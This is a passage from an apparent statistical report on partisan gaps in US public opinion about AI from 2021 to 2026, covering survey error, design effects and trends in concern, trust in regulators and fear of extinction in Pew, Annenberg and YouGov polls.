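If half of a sample of 100 had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the design effect would be 100 × 125 ÷ 100² = 1.25, and the sample would be as precise as a purely random sample of 80. Annenberg's design effect in summer 2026 was 1.67, so its sample of 643 Democrats was about as precise as a purely random sample of 385.

Putting the pieces together:

SE(gap) = √{design effect × [p(D)(1 − p(D)) ÷ n(D) + p(R)(1 − p(R)) ÷ n(R)]}

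SE(change in gap) = √[SE(gap 1)² + SE(gap 2)²]

For the "too little" question, using 1.67 for both surveys:

- February–March: √{1.67 × [0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 654 + 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 510]} = 0.0356, so the gap was 24 points, give or take 7.0.
- June–July: √{1.67 × [0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 643 + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 515]} = 0.0347, so the gap was 22 points, give or take 6.8.
- Change: √(0.0356² + 0.0347²) = 0.0497, so the gap changed by −2 points, give or take 9.7.

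The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 8. Ignoring the design effect would have given a margin of 7.5 points, which is too small. Rounding can also put each of the four percentages off by up to half a point, so the change could be off by up to 2 points before any sampling error.

The calculation treats the two surveys as independent, but 1,241 of the 1,320 people in the summer survey had also taken the spring one. Someone who was unusually worried in March was probably still worried in July, so part of the chance error cancels when the surveys are compared. For the public as a whole, the margin of error on the change in "too little" was about 4.7 points when Annenberg treated the surveys as independent and 3.7 when it followed the same people. If the margin on the party gap shrank in proportion, it would be about 8 points instead of 9.7.

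When a poll publishes only an overall margin of error, the margin on the party gap is about twice that figure, and the margin on a change in the gap between two such polls is about 2.8 times. These multipliers assume that each party makes up about half the sample and that opinion is not too lopsided. With a typical overall margin of 3 points, a change in the gap must exceed about 8 points to be distinguishable from noise. The fall from +9 to +5 between YouGov's May and early June 2026 polls on the pace of AI is well below that. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a similar figure, 8 points, for a change in one candidate's lead over another. Even for Pew's larger AI surveys, with 5,023 people in June 2025 and 3,488 in June 2026, the margin on a change in the party gap from one survey to the other is about 5 points.

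### How many people a 5-point change requires

Turning the formula around gives the number of respondents needed in each party in each survey:

n = z² × design effect × S ÷ (change)²

Here S is the sum of the four p(1 − p) terms, which is 0.83 for the "too little" question. Setting *z* to 1.96 gives a margin of 5 points. That margin is too wide to detect a 5-point change reliably, because if the true change is 5 points, the estimate is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. To detect such a change four times out of five, *z* has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.

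| Respondents per party, per survey | Margin on the change | Chance of detecting a true 5-point change |
|---|---|---|
| 510 to 654 (Annenberg) | ±9.7 | 17% |
| 1,000 | ±7.3 | 27% |
| 2,130 | ±5.0 | 50% |
| 4,350 | ±3.5 | 80% |

To reach 4,350 people per party, a pollster has to interview almost 10,000 adults each time, because independents also take part. Pew's entire American Trends Panel has about that many members (Gramlich 2024, *Q&A*). A pollster who interviews the same people again needs fewer people.

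These margins cover sampling error only. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls in which the real margin was 6 to 7 points, about double the 3 points that pollsters usually report. If a pollster makes the same error every time, the measured change is still correct because the error cancels when one result is subtracted from another. If something about the poll changes, the error may not cancel.

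### Apparent change from the poll itself

In November 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began the question with a sentence on what they do. From December 2022, it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" without that sentence, according to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Any difference between those two surveys could come from the new wording. The new wording can't explain the rise in concern from 38% to 52%, because that rise came later, between two surveys that used the same question.

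Adding a middle option can change the result much more. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that Gallup found about 71% of Americans opposed to AI data centers in their area in early March 2026. Annenberg found 49% opposed at about the same time, but 30% of its respondents chose "neither". Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same as Gallup's figure. The party gap changed much less, from +18 points among everyone Annenberg asked to +20 among those who took a side. It would have changed more if one party had chosen "neither" much more often than the other.

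**Interview mode.** People answer more bluntly online than to an interviewer. In a randomized experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Methods can matter* (2015), 36% of Republicans told an interviewer they had a "very unfavorable" view of Hillary Clinton, while 53% said so online. Party gaps on policy usually differ less between modes. Pew Research Center's *Trends are a cornerstone of public opinion research* compared phone and online surveys from the same month and found that the average party gap on ten political values was 36 points by phone and 39 online. One of the larger differences was on whether newcomers threaten American customs and values, with a party gap of 39 points by phone and 47 online.

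Pew's panel was fully online from October 2016 until June 2024, when it began to offer phone interviews to people who are offline or dislike online surveys. Its AI surveys from August 2024 onward therefore differ slightly in mode from the earlier ones. This difference probably has a tiny effect on the party gap. If 5% of panelists answered by phone, and the gap among them was 8 points smaller than among online respondents, the overall gap would shrink by 0.4 points. Pew also hired a new company to run its interviews that year, so mode was not the only change.

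Two pollsters can find opposite trends on what looks like the same subject. Annenberg's party gap in opposition to local data centers went from +18 to +15 between its two surveys in 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), Public First found that between January and July opposition rose from 33% to 53% among Harris voters but only from 26% to 33% among Trump voters, so the gap grew from +7 to +20. Public First asked about a data center within 3 miles of home, grouped people by vote and started earlier than Annenberg. If its samples were about as large as Annenberg's, the margin of error on the 16-point difference between the two trends would be about 15 points, so chance could explain most of the difference but probably not all of it.

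The mix of people who agree to be interviewed can also change, even when the method doesn't. MysteryPollster's *Another 'Phantom Swing'?* (2019) describes "phantom swings" in the 2012 and 2016 campaigns, when polls shifted because different people were answering, although voters' preferences had hardly changed. Pollsters identified these swings by going back to people they had already interviewed. A surplus of Democrats doesn't by itself distort a party gap, because each party's percentage is calculated separately. But the gap would be distorted if, after a week of news about AI, the Democrats who responded were mainly those who worry about it.

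**Answers near 0% or 100%.** In both Annenberg surveys, only 8% of Americans said government had done "too much" to regulate AI. If the parties are equal in size and nobody else is counted, the largest possible gap is 16 points, with 16% in one party and none in the other. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026, which cuts the largest possible gap from 36 points to 18. The party gap could therefore shrink simply because fewer people in total give that answer. The odds ratio is a useful check because it has no such ceiling.

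### Changing minds and changing parties

The group of people who call themselves Democrats changes between a 2021 survey and a 2026 one because older members die, younger ones come of age and some people switch parties, as Downey points out in *Polarization and partisan sorting*. Sean Bock and Landon Schnabel followed General Social Survey respondents from 2016 to 2020. In Good Authority's *More Americans than usual have been changing parties*, they report that 70% of partisans kept their party, about 10% moved to the other party and 15% became independents.

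Suppose a pollster interviews 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans in spring, and finds that 60 of the Democrats and 40 of the Republicans support a law on AI, a gap of +20. By autumn, one of two things has happened:

- Ten Democrats who oppose the law have become Republicans, and ten Republicans who support it have become Democrats. Nobody has changed their mind about the law.
- Ten Democrats who opposed the law now support it, and ten Republicans who supported it now oppose it. Nobody has changed party.

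| What happened | Gap in spring | Autumn gap, by party in autumn | Autumn gap, by party in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| People changed party | +20 | +40 | +20 |
| People changed their minds | +20 | +40 | +40 |

A pollster who groups people by the party they name in autumn gets 70% against 30% whether people changed their opinions or their party, and so can't tell which happened. Grouping the same people by the party they named in spring separates the two explanations. Any growth in the gap that remains comes from changed opinions, and any that disappears came from people changing party. If both happened, the analyst can report the two amounts separately.

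The best measure of party comes from an interview held before the first opinion question, so that neither set of opinions can have affected it. Annenberg did this in the spring of 2026, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) notes that Pew did too. This protects the party measure within a single survey, but respondents' recorded party can still change over a trend if the pollster updates its records between surveys.

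The party gap can change when a pollster groups respondents differently, even if their answers stay the same. In Annenberg's May 2026 report, 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, a gap of +12. The August report grouped some of the same people differently and gives 45% and 38% for the same interviews, a gap of +7. Interview mode can also shift people between groups. Pew Research Center's *Changing Partisan Coalitions in a Politically Divided Nation* explains that fewer people remain independents without a lean when they answer online. The additional partisans are probably weakly attached to their party, which would tend to narrow the gap.

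Most sorting in the past came from people changing their views. According to Levendusky's *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort* (2009), of the people whose party and ideology came to match between 1994 and 1996, 75% changed how they described their ideology, 9% changed party and 16% changed both. On abortion, by contrast, people who disagreed with their party most often changed neither their view nor their party, and Killian and Wilcox found that pro-life Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to become Republicans.

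*Changing Sides or Changing Minds?* (Carsey and Layman, 2006) argues that people who know where the parties stand on an issue and think it important may change party over it, while those who know but don't much care adopt their party's view. This suggests that party switching over AI would occur mostly among the few voters who consider it a leading issue. Other voters would be more likely to change their opinion on AI once they could see a clear difference between the parties.

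### Unreliable answers

People do not always give the same answer twice, even if they haven't changed their mind. They may misread the question, click the wrong box or have no settled view. Such errors weaken correlations. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that reflects real differences between people, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no error at all. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

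observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of party × reliability of opinion)

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of party × reliability of opinion)

The correlation (phi) between party and answering "too little" was 0.25 in Annenberg's spring survey. If party were measured with a reliability of 0.9 and the opinion with a reliability of 0.6, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.25 ÷ √0.54 = 0.34, and party would explain about 12% of the variance instead of 6%. Those reliabilities are assumptions, and the correction is only approximate for yes-or-no questions. It assumes that errors are unrelated to a person's true view, but someone whose true answer is "yes" can only err towards "no".

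Reliability can also rise over time, which can look like sorting. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. If people answer more consistently as they learn about a subject, and reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the measured correlation with party would rise from 0.21 to 0.25 even if the true correlation stayed at 0.30.

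To measure reliability, a researcher can ask the same people the same question again. The difficulty is choosing how long to wait. After ten minutes they may remember their first answer, and after several months some will really have changed their mind. The correlation between two interviews combines both effects:

correlation between interviews = reliability × stability of true opinion

In Annenberg's data, the correlation between spring and summer answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64. This could mean a reliability of 0.64 and no real change in opinion, or a reliability of 0.8 and a stability of 0.8. In the second case, using 0.64 as the reliability would overcorrect for measurement error.

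A third interview can separate the two, by a method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. If reliability stays the same throughout:

reliability = (correlation of 1 and 2 × correlation of 2 and 3) ÷ correlation of 1 and 3

Suppose people are interviewed three times, and their answers in consecutive interviews correlate at 0.64. If the first and third interviews also correlate at 0.64, reliability is 0.64 and nobody's true opinion has changed relative to anyone else's. If the first and third correlate at only 0.51, real changes have built up over the longer period, and reliability is 0.8.

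### Pooling many polls

A single pair of AI polls is unlikely to detect a small change in the party gap, but many pairs combined might. Combining nine pairs like Annenberg's would reduce the margin of error from 9.7 points to about 3.2 if all nine measured the same trend. Pollsters ask different questions, so the trends they measure would differ somewhat. A multilevel model accounts for this by estimating both the average trend and how much trends vary across questions and pollsters.

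One reasonable version predicts the log odds of an answer, from question *q* by pollster *s* in year *t*:

log odds = a(q) + h(s) + c × t + P × [b(type) + u(q) + v(s) + g(type) × t]

P is +½ for Democrats and −½ for Republicans. The terms are:

- a(q), h(s) and c: how common the answer is for each question and pollster, and how that changes over time in both parties.
- b(type): the party gap for each type of question, such as concern, catastrophic risk, regulation or trust, at the starting date.
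- u(q) and v(s): how far the gap for a given question or pollster differs from the usual gap for that type.
- g(type): how much the gap changes each year. This is the figure the model is for.

The model treats u(q) and v(s) as draws from bell curves centered on zero and estimates the width of each curve from the data. It therefore pulls an unusual gap in one small poll most of the way back towards the average, but barely moves a gap that appears in several large polls. Answers have to be coded in a consistent direction before the model is fitted, or a rise in "too little" would cancel a rise in "too much". The results are easier to read as predicted percentages for each party than as log odds.

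Such a model needs the percentage giving each answer in each party, the number of people in each party, the design effect, the interview dates, the exact wording and the way the pollster treated leaners. It also needs some questions that more than one pollster has asked. If only Annenberg asks one question and only YouGov asks another, the model can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the pollster. Questions that the same pollster repeats are the most useful, because the pollster's usual bias cancels out when the results are compared. Pollsters who interview the same people repeatedly, as Pew and Annenberg do, should ideally release individual answers, so that the model doesn't treat one person's repeated answers as coming from different people.

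Nobody seems to have published a pooled model of this kind for AI. The closest template is Baldassarri and Gelman's set of issue-by-issue trends, but their 32 years of data came from a single academic survey, so they did not need terms for different pollsters. AI polls cover about five years. Pew's topline documents for its 2025 and 2026 surveys give answers only for adults as a whole, so anyone building the model would have to collect the party figures from reports or the raw data.

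## Pew's repeated surveys of concern and trust, 2021 to 2026

In August 2024, Pew Research Center found that Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt that the federal government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it. Pew has also asked about general concern over AI in six surveys since November 2021. Republicans were 14 points more likely than Democrats to express concern in 2021, but by June 2025 Democrats were 1 point more likely to do so. Both changes are far larger than sampling error.

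### Pew's samples

Pew recruited the first members of its panel in 2014, at the end of a telephone survey, and switched in 2018 to mailing invitations to random addresses. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports that Pew invited all 12,448 active members to its December 2022 survey and that 11,004 took part. The next survey, in summer 2023, had 11,201 respondents. Later samples were smaller, with 5,410 people in August 2024, 5,023 in June 2025 and 3,488 in June 2026.

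In August 2024, 91% of the panel members Pew invited completed the survey, according to Pew Research Center (2025), but the response rate was about 3% after accounting for people who never joined the panel or later dropped out. Pew weights its samples by party, in combination with race and voter registration, so a shortage of Republicans on the panel would not distort its totals. But weighting can't correct the results if the Republicans who stay for years feel differently about technology from those who leave. That error probably affects trends less than levels.

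Pew publishes margins of error for men, women and age groups, but not for the parties. In August 2024 the margin was 2.3 points for men and 2.1 for women. Each party, counting leaners, makes up a little under half of the sample, so its margin should be about the same. The margin on the gap between the parties would then be a little over 3 points, and the margin on a change in that gap between two surveys of about 5,000 people would be roughly 4.5 points.

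### Concern about AI in daily life

This table shows the share of people who said the increased use of AI in daily life made them "more concerned than excited". Phi is calculated assuming the parties are equal in size.

| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | −14 | −0.14 |
| December 2022 | 38% | no figure | no figure | probably negative | |
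| July–August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | −13 | −0.13 |
| August 2024 | 51% | no figure | no figure | probably negative | |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | +1 | +0.01 |
| June 2026 | 52% | no figure | no figure | unknown | |

Anderson and Bishop discuss party figures for only three of the six surveys, but they write that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, which suggests the gap was also negative in 2022 and 2024. For June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports answers by age but not by party.

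Party predicted concern about AI only weakly even in 2021, when it explained about 2% of the variation in answers. Education accounts for little of that year's gap between the parties. Pew Research Center (2022) found that 40% of people without a bachelor's degree were more concerned than excited, compared with 32% of graduates. If the share of graduates was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, education would have produced a party gap of 0.12 × 8, or about 1 point. Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap either, since Kennedy and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the parties in people's ability to recognize everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters and face-recognizing cameras.

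A more plausible explanation is that many Republicans associated AI with social media companies. In the 2021 survey, Republicans were considerably more negative than Democrats about the algorithms those companies use to find false information. Seven in ten Americans thought these algorithms were causing political views to be censored. Pew did not test whether this opinion made people more worried about AI in general.

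Concern then rose sharply and almost equally in both parties, by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2021 and 2023. Nearly all of the increase came after December 2022, as the public was discovering ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that the increase was also similar among people who had heard a lot about AI (16 points) and those who had heard a little (19 points).

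### Lasting agreement or crossing trends

In June 2025, Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025) reported that 39% of each party felt equally concerned and excited about AI, while 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were more excited than concerned. The overlap between the parties' answers was 99%.

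This result may mean that Democrats and Republicans have formed a lasting shared view, or that their opinions were moving in opposite directions and happened to meet when Pew asked.

The changes since 2023 favor the second reading. Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5, each with a margin of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. Democratic concern therefore rose by 14 points relative to Republican concern, give or take about 4. If the same events had been bringing everyone to the same view, the parties should have moved in the same direction, as they did between 2021 and 2023. The opposing changes nearly canceled out, so overall concern fell by only 2 points.

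Several results from 2026 also suggest that the gap has passed zero, with Democrats now more concerned than Republicans. In the Annenberg survey early that year, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the country. Axios (2026) reported similar differences in its annual poll with the Harris Poll. Some 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, a gap of −9. Some 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages, a gap of +8. None of these questions is the same as Pew's, and people can disagree about jobs while being equally concerned overall.

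Pew's June 2026 total is a limited test of the crossing explanation. Between the summers of 2023 and 2025, Republican concern fell by almost 5 points a year and Democratic concern rose by almost 3. If both trends had continued, about 45% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats would have been more concerned than excited in June 2026, a gap of +9. The total would have been about 49%, but Pew found 52%. Chance could just about explain the 3-point difference. If it doesn't, Republican concern had stopped falling or Democratic concern had begun to rise faster. A total of 52% is consistent with both parties at 52%, or with Republicans at 48% and Democrats at 56%.

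Pew could largely settle the question by publishing its June 2026 results by party. A gap of +6 or more would be a statistically clear change from the +1 of 2025 and would support the crossing explanation. A smaller gap would be consistent with both explanations, and a good case for lasting agreement would require several more surveys in which the two parties' figures rose and fell together.

The parties' age profiles are too similar for age to explain much of the change in the party gap. Axios suggested that age could be part of the explanation, because younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. Concern did rise among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and it fell among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 52% and then 47%. But suppose that the share of people under 30 is 7 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, while the shares aged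 50 to 64 and 65 or over are 6 and 5 points lower. The changes in concern at each age between 2023 and 2025 would then account for only about 1 point of the 14-point change in the party gap.

Republicans and Democrats agreed on at least one specific danger of AI before 2025. In a 2024 survey on the presidential campaign, Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans, including nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats, were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread fake information about the candidates. The parties may have agreed because each had a candidate to protect.

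### Confidence in government and companies

In August 2024 and February 2026, Pew asked people how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports the party figures for the first survey, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports them for the second, which had 5,119 respondents. The table shows the share with "not too much" confidence or none.

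| Little or no confidence in | Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | August 2024 | 70% | 54% | −16 | −0.16 |
| US government | February 2026 | 61% | 74% | +13 | +0.14 |
| US companies | August 2024 | 60% | 59% | −1 | −0.01 |
| US companies | February 2026 | 53% | 65% | +12 | +0.12 |

The swing on government is the difference between the two gaps:

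swing = 13 − (−16) = +29 points

margin = √(3.2² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.5 points

The true swing was therefore probably between 24 and 34 points. Democrats account for about two-thirds of it, since their doubts rose by 20 points while Republican doubts fell by 9. The swing on companies was +13 points, with about the same margin of error, and the two parties contributed almost equally to it.

Party explained about 3% of the variation in answers on government in 2024 and 2% in 2026, even though the direction of the party gap reversed between those years. Squaring phi removes its sign, so an analyst who looked only at R² might have concluded that little had changed.

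### Trust in the United States, the European Union and China

Pew asked a related question in March 2025, nine weeks after Trump returned to office. This time it named three possible regulators and asked 3,605 people how much they trusted each to regulate AI effectively. The margin of error on each party gap is about 4 percentage points.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
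| Trust the United States | 54% | 36% | −18 |
| Distrust the United States | 38% | 56% | +18 |
| Trust the European Union | 33% | 54% | +21 |
| Distrust China | 81% | 73% | −8 |

Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union than their own country. Among Republicans, 52% distrusted the European Union. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China, which had the smallest partisan gap of the three.

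Neither party trusted regulators more across the board. The partisan gap in trust in the United States was 39 points apart from the gap for the European Union, in answers from the same people in the same week. A general difference between the parties in faith in regulation, or in how well they thought anyone could control AI, would have moved both gaps in the same direction.

### The president's-party effect

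People tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House, and this president's-party effect is not specific to AI. Surveys since the 1970s have usually found more trust in "the government in Washington" among supporters of the president's party, and the gap tends to reverse when the other party wins the presidency. Opinions of the economy follow a similar pattern. After the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, the winners' supporters became more optimistic about the economy within weeks and the losers' supporters more pessimistic, although jobs and prices had hardly changed.

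Pew's figures on confidence in government follow the same pattern once they are grouped by who held the White House:

| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | August 2024 (Biden) | February 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| President's party | 54% | 61% |
| Other party | 70% | 74% |
| Difference | 16 | 13 |

If Democrats and Republicans differed on this question only because of which party held the presidency, the gap between them would be the same size in both years. The gaps were 16 and 13 points, a difference within the margin of error. Doubts also grew by 7 points in the president's party and 4 in the other, so control of the White House cannot explain all of the change.

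The Next Web (2026) offers another explanation, that the public had noticed Washington had failed to produce a coherent set of AI rules. This could explain the rise in doubt among all adults, from 62% to 67%, and perhaps some of the increase among Democrats, but it can't explain why Republicans became less doubtful over the same period.

Two surveys can't prove that the change of president caused the reversal, because something else that happened between them could have caused it. In Pew's March 2025 survey, Democrats were already more distrustful than Republicans by 18 points, though the results aren't strictly comparable because Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." instead of confidence in "the U.S. government". Trump had revoked Biden's AI order by then, but few voters can have followed the details. The Senate had not yet voted on the moratorium on state AI laws, and Trump's order against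 those laws was almost nine months away. This timing fits a reaction to the presidency better than a reaction to AI policy.

Some evidence points to an even earlier change. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a project that measures American support for AI development daily. From December 2024, after the election but before Trump took office, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The paper suggests that people's support for powerful new technologies may depend on how much power their party has in the federal government. If so, the effect of the president's party extends beyond trust in regulators and could also have contributed to the fall in Republican concern.

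Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, as Landers reported, but Trump remains president. If Democrats' doubts about federal regulation depend on overall party control in Washington, the share with doubts should fall somewhat in 2027. If they depend only on who is president, the share should stay near 74% until at least 2029. New AI laws could make the result harder to interpret by giving Democrats a better reason for confidence.

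The effect explains much less about whether people want regulation. In August 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, a gap of 9 points (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The parties were much further apart in 2021, when an average of 61% of Republicans feared that the government would go too far and an average of 64% of Democrats feared it would not go far enough (NHPR, 2022, *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars*). At most 39% of Republicans could have shared the Democrats' worry, so the gap was at least 25 points.

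The 2021 figures are averages and the 2024 figures come from a single question, so the size of the change is uncertain. But Biden was president both times, so a change of party in the White House can't explain why Republicans came to worry more about weak regulation. By 2024 most of them wanted the government to do enough about AI but doubted that it could do so effectively.

### Views of companies as a partial check

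Confidence in companies helps to show how much of the 29-point swing was specific to government, because the president does not run the companies. If party views of everyone involved in AI had changed for some general reason, confidence in government and in companies should have changed by similar amounts. Subtracting the swing on companies leaves:

29 − 13 = 16 points

The margin of error is about 6 points if the two swings are independent, and probably less because the same people answered both questions. Slightly more than half of the reversal was therefore specific to government. The 13-point swing on companies is close to the 14-point swing in general concern between 2023 and 2025, which suggests the parties' feelings about AI as a whole changed by about that much.

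Sixteen points is only a rough estimate of the effect of the president's party. It is too high if some Democrats lost confidence because of Trump's AI policies and would have reacted the same way if a Democratic president had adopted them. It is too low if the party in the White House also affects what people think of AI companies.

The Axios Harris poll, which rates the reputations of 100 well-known companies, gives some reason to think that it does. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference had grown to 12 points. These are points on a reputation score, so they can't be compared directly with Pew's percentages of people. Axios also reported widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, and said that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured some Republicans.

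Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, differed by only 1 point in 2026. Earlier that year, the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans had simply grown fonder of AI companies, they should have rated Anthropic much higher than Democrats did, as happened with OpenAI. The small gap makes more sense if people judge a company partly by its relations with the president.

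This comparison is based on one company, and Axios gives no earlier figure for Anthropic, so we can't tell whether the gap had changed. Anthropic is also less familiar to the public. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude. People who know little about a company may have no partisan view of it, whatever its relations with the White House.

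Even so, at least some of the 13-point swing on companies was probably a reaction to Trump's presidency. The change in the president's party would then account for more than 16 of the 29 points on government.

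## YouGov and media polls on catastrophic risk and the pace of AI

Party hardly predicts whether Americans fear that AI could end humanity. In spring 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about it, and both figures had risen by about the same amount in a year. Republicans were more pessimistic than Democrats about AI's effect on society by 18 points in 2024, but Democrats were more pessimistic by 10 points in 2026.

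YouGov's tables count people who lean toward a party as independents. Independents made up 39% of the 2026 sample, so each party's percentage usually comes from only 300 to 400 people.

### Concern that AI will end the human race

YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was slightly lower in YouGov's November survey, and it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It then rose to 43% in YouGov (2025) and 45% in YouGov's *AI* (2026).

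| Survey | Respondents | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | no figure | no figure | | |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | no figure | no figure | | |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | no figure | no figure | | |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | no figure | no figure | | |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 38% | 35% | +3 | 0.03 |
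| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | no figure | no figure | | |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 52% | 48% | +4 | 0.04 |

A phi of 0.04 means party explains less than 0.2% of the variation in answers. But the samples are small. When survey weights average 1, the design effect is 1 plus their variance, which gives 1.85 for the March 2025 survey and 1.65 for the 2026 one. The margin of error is then about 10 points on each party gap and about 14 on the change in the gap between the surveys. The true gap in 2026 could be anywhere from −6 to +14 points.

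Concern grew by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. Both increases exceed their margins of error and are clearer than the gap between the two parties. Concern stayed at 38% among independents.

An older poll suggests that the parties were also close together in 2023. In August of that year, YouGov asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said it could, a gap of −3 and a phi of −0.04. These percentages are much higher because the question was different, and people can believe that something could happen someday without being concerned about it.

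In April 2025, YouGov fielded a poll for the University of Massachusetts Amherst with a firmer statement about the future. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI will threaten the future of humanity, a gap of +7 points (phi = 0.07). A true gap of about 5 points would be consistent with this result and with both of YouGov's own results.

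The same poll found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI, a gap of +12 and a phi of 0.12. Eichen and colleagues described the parties as "of one mind", which is true in that majorities of both agreed. They also found that party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. Because they controlled for ideology, this does not mean Democrats and Republicans answered alike.

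Age used to predict concern about AI far better than party did. In a second YouGov survey in April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over were concerned that AI would end humanity. By spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. The gap closed in three years, which suggests that many people did not have settled opinions on the subject.

### Expected effects on society

YouGov also asks whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be" positive or negative. The table gives the share who said somewhat or very negative.

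| Survey | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1–5, 2023 (different wording) | 2,000 | 29% | 40% | −11 | −0.12 |
| March 18–21, 2024 | 1,145 | 35% | 53% | −18 | −0.18 |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 | 41% | 39% | +2 | 0.02 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 51% | 41% | +10 | 0.10 |

YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) asked about the overall effects of three technologies, listing AI after the internet and smartphones, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. The March 2024 figures, which use the current wording, come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Between that survey and the latest one, the gap between Democrats and Republicans moved by 28 points, give or take about 14, as Democrats became 16 points more pessimistic and Republicans 12 points less so. Independents barely changed.

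These results offer modest support for the view that the parties' levels of concern were crossing when Pew found them equal in June 2025. YouGov's gap was also close to zero that year and had reached +10 by the following spring. But the 10-point gap is only just outside the margin of error, and the 8-point change since 2025 is well inside it.

Much of the shift among Democrats came after Trump took office, but some came before. Pessimism about AI among all adults rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, according to YouGov, and was 46% in spring 2026. These totals don't show most of the partisan change, because Republicans were becoming less pessimistic for at least part of that time.

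Why did the party gap on society reverse while the gap on extinction stayed small? One possible reason is that a question about "society" leaves people free to think of whatever worries them most, and Democrats and Republicans have different worries. Between February 18 and March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults about the effects of technology in general:

| Concerned about technology's effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
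|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 75% | 39% | +36 |
| Economic inequality | 70% | 44% | +26 |
| Discrimination | 70% | 44% | +26 |
| The end of the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| Moral values | 63% | 75% | −12 |

The parties disagreed about the environment, inequality and moral values long before anyone connected those subjects with AI, but they have no comparable history of disagreeing about human extinction. As Democrats heard more about data centers' use of power and water, or about the wealth of technology companies, they may have become more pessimistic about AI without becoming more afraid of extinction than Republicans.

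### Whether AI is developing too fast

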